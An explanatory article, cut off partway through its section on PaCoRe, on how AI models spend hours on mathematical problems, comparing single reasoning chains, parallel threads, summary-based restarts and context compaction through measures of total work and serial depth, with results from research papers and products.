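# One long chain or many threads: how AI systems spend hours on a mathematical problem

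## What counts as one chain, parallel threads or a restart?

Large language models are the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They answer most questions within seconds, but on hard mathematical problems they can work for hours before answering. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had remained unproved for about fifty years.

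Accounts of such runs often give a duration, but a system that "thought for three hours" about a problem may have spent that time in several ways. It may have written a single line of reasoning, run sixteen lines side by side, stopped every eighteen minutes to write a summary and continued from that, or tried the problem ten times over. These approaches differ in how much computation they use and in how much the later work could build on the earlier work. The second difference matters more for judging whether longer thought in itself makes a system better at mathematics.

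### Tokens, threads and agents

A language model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the whole text as input for the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this loop for the transformer, the design behind most current models. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. A thread is one sequence of generated text in which the model produces each token using the earlier ones as input.

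The written text matters because a model can carry out only a limited number of operations in a row between one token and the next. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this number is at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They call the limit "opaque serial depth". Many operations can run in parallel within those steps, but a computation that needs a longer series of dependent steps has to pass its intermediate results through the text. The limit grows slowly with the length of the text (for Gemma 3 27B, each doubling adds 20 steps to the bound), and the researchers treat that growth as a minor issue for standard models. Opaque serial depth differs from the serial depth defined below, which counts tokens rather than operations inside the model.

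A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can process at once. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's release page for that model family, includes tests on texts of up to a million tokens. A run that outgrows its window needs a restart, which is a new thread on the same problem, with or without notes from the old one. A restart whose notes are a condensed record of the earlier work is a summary handoff. In products this is often called compaction, and OpenAI's *Compact a response* documents it as an operation available to developers.

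An agent is a model that runs in a loop with instructions and often tools, such as web search or a program interpreter. One agent may contain several threads. A round is a stage in which several threads run in parallel and their results are then pooled.

Finally, the checker is whatever decides if a proof is right. At the 2025 olympiad, human coordinators graded Google's solutions. A checker can also be a program such as Lean, which verifies a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that neither Google nor OpenAI used Lean in that contest. A third kind of checker is another model. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* calls for "adversarial agents" that attack every candidate proof. An objection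 from one of these agents can send the other agents back to work, whereas the olympiad coordinators graded finished solutions and so could not affect the run.

### A run as a graph

Computer scientists have a standard way of drawing which steps in a computation depend on which others. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, a set of university lecture notes, draws each instruction as a dot, with an arrow from one dot to another when the second has to wait for the first. The number of dots is the "work", and the length of the longest path along the arrows is the "span". *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses the same picture for reasoning problems but calls work "size" and span "depth".

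For a run on a mathematical problem, let each dot be a stretch of generated text, and let each arrow show what one stretch passed on to another. That might be the full text, a summary, a list of lemmas or a checker's verdict. Three quantities then describe the run:

- Total work, W, is the number of tokens generated in the run, over all threads.
- Serial depth, D, is the number of tokens on the longest path in which each part depends on the part before.
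- Average width is W/D. It is about 1 for a single chain.

Under Westrick's rules, W and D both add when one stretch follows another. When two stretches run side by side, W adds but D takes only the longer one. Suppose a model writes a plan of 10,000 tokens, hands it to two threads that write 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, and then writes up the result in 5,000. W is 95,000, D is 10,000 + 50,000 + 5,000 = 65,000, and the average width is just under 1.5.

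Researchers already measure similar quantities. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a method for training models to split their reasoning into threads, reports the ratio of total tokens to "token latency", which is in effect W/D. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well a main agent delegates, counts "critical steps", a measure taken from work on the model Kimi K2.5. Each wave of parallel subagents counts for as many steps as its slowest member needs, so the total is a serial depth in steps instead of tokens. The usual distinction between sequential and parallel uses of extra computing power depends on whether there are arrows between computations. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) calls the use sequential when later computations depend on earlier ones and parallel when they run independently, as when a model answers the same question many times and the final answer is chosen by majority vote.

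The arrows show only that earlier text was available to the model, which may not have used it. If a model abandons an approach halfway through a thread and starts again from nothing, D still includes every token. Text in view can also be hard to use. OpenAI reports that on a test of picking out the right one of eight similar items in a long text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts twice that long. D is therefore best read as an upper bound on how much of the reasoning built on what came before.

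### Five runs of three hours

If a model writes 50 tokens a second in each thread and never pauses to use a tool, one thread produces 540,000 tokens in three hours (10,800 seconds). The following five runs fit these assumptions.

(a) In one chain, the model writes a single thread for three hours and keeps all its earlier text in view. W and D are both 540,000.

(b) Sixteen copies of the model run as independent threads, each writing 540,000 tokens and exchanging nothing with the others. W is 8.64 million. D stays at 540,000 because no arrow leads from one thread to another.

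(c) The model works in ten segments linked by summaries. Each segment is 54,000 tokens long, including a 2,000-token summary at the end. The next segment is a new thread that starts with only the problem and that summary. W is about 540,000. D is also about 540,000, because each summary depends on the segment before it and each new segment depends on the summary. But only 2,000 tokens carry over from each segment to the next, so the last segment starts with a 2,000-token summary in place of 486,000 tokens of earlier work.

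(d) The model makes ten attempts in a row, each starting from the bare problem. It writes 54,000 tokens per attempt and discards them before the next. W is again 540,000, but D is only 54,000 because no attempt depends on any other.

(e) The system runs five rounds of sixteen threads. Each thread writes 108,000 tokens, which takes 36 minutes. A pooling step then combines the round's results, and the next sixteen threads start from them. W is 5 × 16 × 108,000, or 8.64 million, and D is about 540,000, plus any text the pooling step adds.

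The last column of the table shows the cost of output tokens at $30 per million, the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol at its release. It excludes input costs.

| Run | W | D | W/D | Threads at once | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One chain | 540,000 | 540,000 | 1 | 1 | $16 |
| (b) Sixteen independent threads | 8.64 million | 540,000 | 16 | 16 | $259 |
| (c) Ten segments with summaries | about 540,000 | about 540,000 | about 1 | 1 | $16 |
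| (d) Ten fresh attempts | 540,000 | 54,000 | 10 | 1 | $16 |
| (e) Five rounds of sixteen threads | 8.64 million | about 540,000 | about 16 | 16 | $259 |

The duration is three hours in every row. If the speed is known, the duration sets an upper limit on D, because a dependent path cannot be longer than what one thread could write in that time. Run (d) shows how far below this limit D can fall. The duration sets a limit on W only if the number of threads is also known.

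A price puts an upper limit on W but doesn't show how the work was divided among threads. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000 in GPT-5.6 Sol tokens, as Willison (2026) reported. At $30 per million output tokens, $2,000 buys about 67 million, so W for each proof was below that. At 50 tokens a second, a single thread would take about fifteen days to produce 67 million tokens, while sixty-four parallel threads would take less than six hours at the same total cost.

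W and D are nearly identical for (a) and (c), and for (b) and (e), but the runs in each pair differ in what information the arrows carry. In (a) the model can look back at a failed calculation from the first ten minutes; in (c) it can do so only if the calculation made it into the summary. In (b) a lemma that one thread finds in the first half hour is of no use to the other fifteen, while in (e) all sixteen threads of the next round can start from it, provided the pooling step identifies it as useful. A usable description of a run therefore needs W, D and some account of what information passed across each join.

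Run (d) has an average width of 10, although only one thread ran at a time, because W/D measures how much of the work could have been done in parallel. For Westrick, the same ratio is the greatest speed-up that extra processors could bring. With ten copies of the model, the ten attempts would take eighteen minutes and have the same chance of success. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that direct teams of subagents, instead reports a "parallelism rate", the average number of subagents actually running at once. Running many subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster run. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate in that test, yet it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer at once. *SwarmBench* attributes the difference to how well the main agent arranges the work, since subagents can spend their time waiting or repeating each other's work.

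### Single agent, single prompt, single chain

Descriptions of long runs often use one of three similar-sounding phrases. "Single prompt" describes what a person typed, "single agent" describes how the software is organised, and "single chain" describes the graph, which is one thread with everything earlier in view. A run with a single prompt or a single agent is not necessarily a single chain.

The cycle double cover proof came from a single prompt, in which OpenAI allowed up to 64 agents at a time, asked for varied approaches, and specified that most agents should not be told which approach was currently the favourite. A root agent was to combine and challenge the results and launch new rounds. This setup is much closer to run (e) than to run (a). OpenAI also told the system to spend at least eight hours before giving up, an instruction that Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another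 50-year-old math conjecture* described as perhaps the most important line in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour with 64 subagents in parallel, so the time requested in a prompt is a poor guide to how long a run actually takes.

A single prompt can also start parallel work that the user didn't ask for. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a simple prompt and one conversational turn per problem. Google, as quoted by Willison, describes Deep Think at the olympiad as exploring and combining several solutions at once "rather than pursuing a single, linear chain of thought".

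The term "single agent" is no more reliable. The sample code in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* creates one agent, with a setting that lets three subagents run concurrently. OpenAI's developer guide *Multi-agent* describes how a single request can grow into a tree of subagents, each with its own context, while a root agent writes the final answer. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes a similar arrangement, in which a coordinator hands out independent subtasks and merges the results. Reported figures can also mix the levels. In its multi-agent tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured time for the root agent but counted tokens across all the agents. An agent with no subagents may still work like run (c) or run (d).

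OpenAI's guide warns that subagents may help less with a task that depends on "a single ordered chain of reasoning", and recommends one agent when each step depends directly on the last. The research literature uses "chain" more loosely. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses "a single reasoning chain" for a series of complete answers, each of which the model writes with earlier answers as context, and finds that such series often get stuck repeating the same answers. Each new answer increases D, whether or not it makes mathematical progress.

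A single chain in the strict sense can span several prompts. A mathematician who types "go on" ten times in one conversation is still extending one chain, as long as the whole conversation fits in the model's context window. At 50 tokens a second, a chain fills a million-token window in about five and a half hours. After that, the model can continue only if some of the earlier text is removed.

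## How does a run continue when its context window is full?

If the surrounding software does nothing when a thread fills its context window, the run ends mid-argument without an answer. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* that even before that point, models near the end of their token budget tend to rush to an incomplete or wrong answer instead of reporting partial progress.

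Long threads also take a lot of computation and memory. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores sets of numbers called keys and values in a KV cache, which it reads each time it produces a new token. Because the cache grows with the thread, a thread ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much attention computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cache for a million-token thread fills the entire memory of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, even when the model has only 1.5 billion parameters.

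### Four ways to make room

The simplest remedy is to delete old text by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the last few thousand tokens. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes two such rules for Claude, one that clears old tool results and one that clears old blocks of the model's thinking. These rules require almost no computation, but they apply regardless of content, so a lemma from the first hour is deleted along with the failed calculations around it.

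Software can also delete parts of the KV cache and keep others. This differs slightly from deleting words because the remaining keys and values can hold traces of the deleted text, which was still in context when the model computed them.

Another option is a summary handoff, which can keep the important parts of a long argument in a few hundred words. But the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what the later steps will need.

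Finally, a system can keep proved lemmas in a memory outside all the threads. After each thread, it extracts the statements the thread established, verifies them with a checker, and gives the accepted ones to later threads together with the problem. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system of this kind for proofs in Lean, with a graph of lemmas that all branches of a proof can use. When the branches could not share lemmas but the rest of the workflow stayed the same, the system's score fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on a set of olympiad-style problems and from 56.7% to 40.0% on a harder set.

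Many agents combine these methods. The agent in *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) has a "Compress" action, which saves a derivation as a reusable summary, and a "Revise" action, which returns to an earlier step. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) spreads work on a problem over several sessions and keeps a wiki. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an agent for olympiad geometry that uses its memory to sustain more than 200 steps of interaction.

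### Min-Seek keeps only the shortest later thought

Budget Forcing is one way to make a model reason for longer. Whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, the software replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model writes another thought that reconsiders the earlier ones. Accuracy often rises for the first few extra thoughts, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (January 2026), Metel, Cui and colleagues proposed a method, Min-Seek, to prevent this fall.

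Min-Seek always keeps the KV cache of the prompt and of the first thought. Of the later thoughts, it keeps only the shortest so far, and replaces it only when a new thought is strictly shorter. It doesn't check whether a thought is important or correct. The preference for short thoughts is based on an earlier finding that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, probably because the model has trouble recovering from a mistake.

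Metel and colleagues give an example with a 200-token prompt and five thoughts of 400, 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens. The third thought replaces the second, the fourth is not kept in the cache, and the fifth replaces the third. When the model begins its sixth thought, it has 850 tokens in view instead of 1,950. The software also renumbers the positions of the remaining tokens to close the gaps. This keeps the position numbers small, so the run can in principle continue past the model's maximum context length.

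The researchers tested Min-Seek on two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of mathematical problems, one of graduate-level science questions and one of questions from many subjects. They divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy without extra thoughts, and averaged this ratio over the five sets. On the smaller model, the average for Budget Forcing peaked at 1.069 with two extra thoughts. Min-Seek stayed between 1.076 and 1.148 for limits of six thoughts or more, and settled at 1.137 for limits of 100 and above. On the larger model, Budget Forcing peaked at 1.090 and Min-Seek settled just above 1.095. Budget Forcing was also slower, by 44.0% on the larger model and 29.4% on the smaller one.

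For the larger model, Min-Seek's long-run accuracy is only slightly above the best that Budget Forcing reached. Its main advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of thoughts in advance. The evidence is also limited in scale, because the researchers ran each question once per setting and stopped adding thoughts once a run passed 32,768 tokens, which is about eleven minutes of writing at 50 tokens a second.

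Min-Seek is a "sequential" method, but its serial depth is much smaller than the amount of text suggests. A thought that is not the shortest so far is deleted before the next one begins, so no later thought depends on it. Only the record-breaking thoughts form a chain. If the lengths came in random order, 100 later thoughts would include about five records (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2), and the other ninety-five would be side branches. Later thoughts can absorb ideas only from the first thought and from those that were once the shortest, although Metel and colleagues argue that they can absorb useful ideas from deleted thoughts. A long Min-Seek run therefore resembles repeated sampling that favours short attempts, and the researchers identify a voting method that also favours short attempts as Min-Seek's parallel counterpart.

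### Restarts that models learn in training

Min-Seek works on a model without further training, but other researchers train models to work across restarts. Aghajohari and colleagues built Delethink, a training environment that cuts the reasoning into chunks and carries the end of each chunk word for word into the next. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) taught models to write a summary at each break. A follow-up, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Gao and colleagues built Intern-S1-MO, an olympiad agent with a library of lemmas. In the table, AIME 2024 is a US school contest with numerical answers.

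| System | Length of each segment | Carried into the next thread | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink | 8,000 tokens | The last 4,000 tokens, plus the first 100 of the run | Reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Equal to or better than ordinary long-chain training with the same budget of 24,000 tokens |
| InftyThink | Up to 4,000 tokens | A summary of all progress so far | Fine-tuning on 333,000 worked examples | AIME 2024: 44.0%, against 32.9% for ordinary fine-tuning (7 billion parameters) |
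| InftyThink+ | About 6,000 tokens | A summary of about 1,000 tokens | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the whole run | AIME 2024: 50.9%, against 38.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning (1.5 billion parameters) |
| Intern-S1-MO | Up to 64,000 tokens | Lemmas with confidence scores | Imitation of well-formed rounds, then reinforcement learning | 26 of 35 points on the five non-geometry problems of the 2025 olympiad, with four attempts |

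Delethink doesn't tell the model what to leave in the last 4,000 tokens. The model learns what the next chunk needs from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. When Aghajohari and colleagues let the trained model run far beyond its training budget, its accuracy kept rising up to 128,000 tokens, while a conventionally trained model levelled off near the length it had trained on. The Delethink model solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens, although its context never held more than about 8,000. Further training with a budget of 96,000 tokens brought it to 49% on AIME 2024. The researchers estimate that training at an average length of about 96,000 tokens takes 7 months of H100 time with Delethink and 27 with one continuous thread.

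How well a run continues from a summary depends heavily on which model writes the summary. For the original InftyThink training data, a separate, larger model summarised existing solutions. Yan and colleagues also tested restarts without training, in which software stopped a model, asked it for a summary and had it continue. On MATH-500, a set of 500 contest-style problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% this way, compared with 85.5% in one ordinary thread and 88.1% after training on restarts. The researchers suggest that the untrained version lost important information between segments. On AIME 2024, however, the prompted restarts did slightly better than the ordinary thread.

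InftyThink+ gives every segment of a run the same reward, so an early summary gets credit if it helps a later segment reach the answer. Yan and colleagues tested what the model had learned by replacing its summaries with another model's. Before reinforcement learning, the replacement raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, which suggests that the model had learned to write summaries suited to its own later use. Forcing a break every 5,000 tokens, instead of letting the model choose when to stop, also lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Some of the gain over ordinary training may come from longer output rather than better handoffs, because the InftyThink+ model wrote 23,400 tokens per problem, compared with 18,300 under ordinary training.

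Intern-S1-MO works on a larger scale, using about 512,000 tokens for a single problem, eight times its context window. After each round, it summarises its reasoning as lemmas. A verifier then checks each lemma several times in parallel, and the share of checks that the lemma passes is its confidence score. Gao and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested each version on a Chinese contest with a maximum of 260 points. The system scored 178.0 with one round and 201.7 with several rounds and lemmas. Adding confidence scores raised the result only to 203.0. Revising the final proof then raised it to 215.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 232.4. The change from one round to several added both saved lemmas and more total work, so this comparison does not show how much the lemmas contributed.

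The same system officially entered the 2025 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and scored 102 of 126 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 78. It ran 256 parallel searches per problem over up to twelve rounds, so this result does not show how well a single restarted chain performs.

### Compaction in long-running products

*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced a coding model that OpenAI described as its first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". When a session nears the limit, the software compacts the session and the model continues in a fresh window, as often as the task requires. OpenAI reported coherent work over millions of tokens and internal runs of more than 24 hours. A thread that wrote 50 tokens a second for 24 hours would produce 4.3 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window four times. All the test scores in the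 announcement come from runs with compaction switched on, so they do not show how much compaction helps or what it loses.

OpenAI's developer guide describes the handoff as an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to read. The compacted window can also contain some earlier items unchanged. A mathematician using this system can read the resulting proof but cannot inspect the encrypted item to find out which assumptions it preserved.

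Anthropic's approach is to replace earlier context with a written summary. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, presented this as a way to manage long runs with heavy tool use. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, summarization begins by default once the input passes 150,000 tokens, and the system then drops everything before the summary. The default prompt asks Claude for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." Anthropic's newer *Compaction overview* adds an option to keep recent turns word for word and recommends a custom prompt when the default summary omits something a later turn needs. It also gives declining response quality in longer conversations as a reason to compact before the window is full.

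Testers of AI systems use these functions too. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, describes an automatic setting that tries the provider's own compaction first and falls back on a summary. A long test therefore evaluates the method of carrying history into the next window as well as the model.

### When is a restarted run still one line of reasoning?

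Serial depth, D, does not fall at a handoff, even when the summary leaves out most of the earlier work. A restarted run is still one line of reasoning only if the handoff carries everything the later steps need. Continuing from the handoff then gives the same chance of success as continuing from the full text. Aghajohari and colleagues call such reasoning "Markovian", after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its present state.

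A small problem shows how this can fail. Find every prime p that divides 6^(p−1) + 2.

By Fermat's little theorem, if p does not divide 6, then 6^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Such a prime can divide 6^(p−1) + 2 only if it divides 1 + 2 = 3, which means p = 3. But 3 divides 6, so no such prime works. That leaves 2 and 3, the primes that divide 6. For p = 2 the expression is 8, which is divisible by 2, and for p = 3 it is 38, which is not divisible by 3. The only answer is p = 2.

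Now suppose that the window fills after the first step, and the summary records that "6^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p" but omits the condition that p does not divide 6. The next thread correctly deduces from this summary that p must divide 3, and it answers p = 3. If it checks that answer, it finds that 38 is not a multiple of 3 and may conclude that no such prime exists, which is also wrong. More reasoning will not help unless the thread questions the summary.

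Leaving a failed attempt out of the summary causes a different problem. Suppose the first thread had begun with last digits. Every power of 6 ends in 6, so 6^(p−1) + 2 always ends in 8. This shows that 2 divides the number and 5 does not, but it doesn't show whether 3, 7 or any other prime does. If the summary omits this attempt, the next thread may well try last digits again. That adds no false statement to the argument, but the run repeats work it has already done. If every segment of run (c) in the previous section did this, its ten segments would achieve no more than the ten fresh attempts of run (d), although D would still be about 540,000 instead of 54,000.

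A lemma memory is better at preserving a lemma's conditions than at keeping the system from repeating a failed approach. In Lean, the conditions are part of the lemma's formal statement, and Lean rejects any use of the lemma that does not satisfy them. In a library written in ordinary language, whether the conditions are kept depends on how carefully the summariser writes. Neither kind of library has a natural place to record failed approaches. Gao and colleagues save only validated lemmas because they think the surrounding trial and error is of little use for later deductions.

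How much a run needs to carry forward depends on the problem. Aghajohari and colleagues tried Delethink's restarts on two larger open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, without further training. With 16,000 tokens in view at a time, the models solved almost the same AIME problems as with one continuous thread. The researchers then looked for a task on which the method would fail and chose crosswords, where the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. On 7 × 7 grids the restarted runs did about as well as continuous ones, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse. A contest problem with a numerical answer may need only a few facts at any one time, but a long proof with dozens of cases and constants is probably more like the large crossword.

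Losing text can also help, since a thread with a long failed approach in its context may keep returning to it. In the InftyThink experiments, segments of 6,000 tokens did better than segments of 2,000 over the first few restarts, but the advantage later shrank and on some tests reversed. Yan and colleagues suggest that long segments can commit a model to a line of reasoning that it then struggles to revise. A restart lets the model try another line, unless the summary presents the old one as correct, in which case every later thread starts with the same mistake.

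A good handoff would therefore keep the conclusion about a failed approach and discard the pages that led to it. In the example, "Last digits settle only the primes 2 and 5" would be enough. Anthropic's default request for "learnings" might produce such a sentence, but a user with a long proof could write a prompt explicitly requesting the conditions of every lemma and the reason for abandoning each approach.

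## How are parallel threads combined into one answer?

When threads run one after another, each passes a summary to the next. When they run in parallel, the system has to turn their attempts into one answer. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much information the threads share. Independent threads share nothing, and a checker picks an attempt that works. In the most elaborate systems, thousands of threads criticise and rewrite earlier threads' proofs over several rounds. Each round has to wait for the previous one, so these systems lengthen the sequence of steps as well as running many threads at once.

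### Independent attempts and a checker

Suppose one thread solves a problem with probability p. If N threads run independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.02 and N = 100, the chance that every thread fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the success rate is about 87%. A 50% success rate takes 35 threads, and a 99% success rate takes 228.

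The formula requires the success rate on the specific problem, and using an average over many problems can be misleading. If a model always solves 2 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 98, its average is also 2%, but running a hundred threads per problem will still solve only those 2.

It also needs a checker that recognises a right solution. Suppose a checker passes every right proof but also 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 proofs with p = 0.02, 20 are right and pass, as do 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 29% of the proofs that pass are right. Requiring a second, independent check would raise this to 89%, but two checks by the same model may well miss the same gap.

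Using a checker to choose among solutions can give slightly worse results than a single attempt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) drew sets of eight solutions from a model with 1.7 billion parameters on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a contest for school students. At least one of the eight was right 44.3% of the time. A reward model (a model trained to score answers) with 72 billion parameters then picked one solution from each set. Its pick was right 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a single attempt. The reward model did help when the small model's reasoning mode was off, raising the score from 3.4% to 9.0%.

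### Majority voting

If the answer is a number, the system can return the most common answer without using a checker. This is called majority voting, though the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. If 5 of 16 threads reach the right answer, the vote is correct when the other 11 all give different answers, but wrong when 6 of them give the same wrong answer. On a problem with p = 0.02, the right answer gets about 2 votes in 100, so voting is nearly useless with any number of threads.

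Voting does not work for proofs because every thread ends with the same statement, the one in the problem, and two correct proofs rarely share their wording and may not share a method. A vote on a numerical answer doesn't test the reasoning either. A model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Votes can still be useful when they are taken on checkers' verdicts. In one of their tests, Shao and colleagues judged each proof by a majority of eight verdicts from a model trained to find errors.

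Shared mistakes limit what voting can achieve. Threads from the same model share its training and blind spots, so their errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that n threads with correlation γ count as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 0.2, 16 threads count as 4 independent ones and 64 count as 4.7, close to the limit of 5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote. Correlation alone only makes the vote noisier, but adding threads can't correct the vote when a shared cause, such as a tempting misreading of the problem, pushes each thread's chance of being right below one half. In the simplified model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the size of this shared failure determines whether extra threads or longer thought is the better use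 of a large budget.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the parameters the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On MATH-500, it went from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Voting remained at least as useful overall, because reasoning also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

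### One model reads all the threads

A vote uses only each thread's final answer. Another option, often called synthesis or aggregation, is to give the attempts to a model and ask it to write a new solution, correcting errors and combining useful steps. This can recover a correct answer that only one thread found, and can also be applied to proofs.

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this. On the HMMT problems above, voting scored 26.7%, the untrained model asked to merge the eight solutions scored 27.9%, and the trained model scored 32.1%. The score depended on the mixture of training examples. Training only on sets in which the most common answer was wrong gave 28.7%, and keeping every easy set gave 28.9%. The best results came from mixtures in between, which taught the model to keep the most common answer when it was right and reject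 it when it was wrong.

Larger models can merge well without special training. In *HeavySkill*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) shuffled shortened versions of the attempts and told the merging model to judge each argument on its merits instead of following the majority. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest-style problems, GPT-5 scored 70.1% with a single attempt, 73.0% by voting across 16 threads and 82.5% by merging them. At least one thread was right on 91.0% of the problems, so merging still missed some correct answers that the threads had found. Merging can also do worse than voting. With 16 threads of Kimi K2 Thinking on the HMMT problems, at least one thread was right on every problem, but voting scored 93.3% and merging 90.0%.

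In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model to merge its own parallel paths. Each path begins with its own trained marker, which steers it towards a different approach, and while writing a path the model can attend only to the problem and that path's text. When one path finishes, the software stops them all. The model then writes a summary and final answer while attending to the full text of every path through the stored KV cache, so it doesn't need to process that text again. The training set had 6,200 problems, most with six worked solutions.

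ParaThinker averaged 63.2% on four sets of contest problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each. A single path of that length averaged 49.2%, and a vote among eight averaged 60.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ParaThinker beat voting by only 0.6 percentage points (77.0% against 76.4%), so most of the improvement at that size came from having eight attempts. Simply pasting the paths into the prompt of the smaller original model did not help, as its average fell from 47.1% with two paths to 35.7% with eight.

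### Several rounds of threads and merging

After a merge, the system can start new threads from the result and merge again. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of width and rounds separately. Their method keeps a population of 16 solutions. To produce each member of the next population, the model reads four solutions drawn at random and writes an improved one.

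On HMMT 2025, a small Qwen3 model scored 27.2% with a single attempt and 36.2% after one merge of four solutions. It scored 47.6% after ten steps with the full population, compared with 39.2% after ten steps of revising a single solution. Repeated steps and parallel threads each helped, and combining them worked best. The extra tokens do not explain the gain, since a vote over 160 generations, the same number the full ten-step run used, scored only 35.0%.

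The first population largely limits how accurate later solutions can become. On the mathematical problems, the share with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed fairly stable over the steps, while the average accuracy of the solutions gradually rose toward that share. A larger population raises the limit, but a good idea then needs more steps to spread. The solutions also become more alike over the steps, so if a wrong idea takes hold early, fewer alternatives to it remain later.

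Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) present a related method, Parallel-Distill-Refine, in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*. In each round the model writes several drafts, and a distilling step reduces them to a short workspace. The workspace can be a summary of agreements, contradictions and open subgoals, or a few selected drafts. In the next round the model works from only the problem and this workspace. The researchers tried three schedules: one round of 8 drafts, two rounds of 16 and 8, and three rounds of 16, 8 and 4. Each schedule ended with a single final draft.

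They also counted tokens in two ways that correspond closely to W and D. One setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash used 442,000 tokens in total, of which 172,000 were on the path to the final answer, so its average width was only about 2.6. The path was seven times as long as the 24,576 thinking tokens allowed in any one call. The method therefore had a great deal of serial depth, even though its thread counts make it look parallel.

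The same work shows how merging can lose a correct answer. Madaan and colleagues tested a wider schedule, starting with 32 drafts, on four hard 2024 AIME problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed. On each of two problems, 3 of the 32 drafts were right, so a perfect checker would have found the answer to both. Merging produced the right answer in 10 of 16 runs on one problem and 3 of 16 on the other. Either the workspace left out the correct drafts, or the next round failed to use them.

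None of the 32 drafts was right on the other two problems. A narrower schedule had solved one of these in 1 of 16 runs, but the wider one never solved it. The researchers attribute such losses to "summary drift", in which the workspace gives too much weight to a wrong pattern and later rounds reinforce it. In a separate test they passed on only wrong drafts, and accuracy dropped sharply, more for OpenAI's o3-mini than for Gemini.

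### PaCoRe

In *PaCoRe* (January 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues combined many threads, short messages and training aimed specifically at synthesis. The name stands for Parallel Coordinated Reasoning, and a run has four steps:

1. The system launches a set of threads that see only the problem and work independently.
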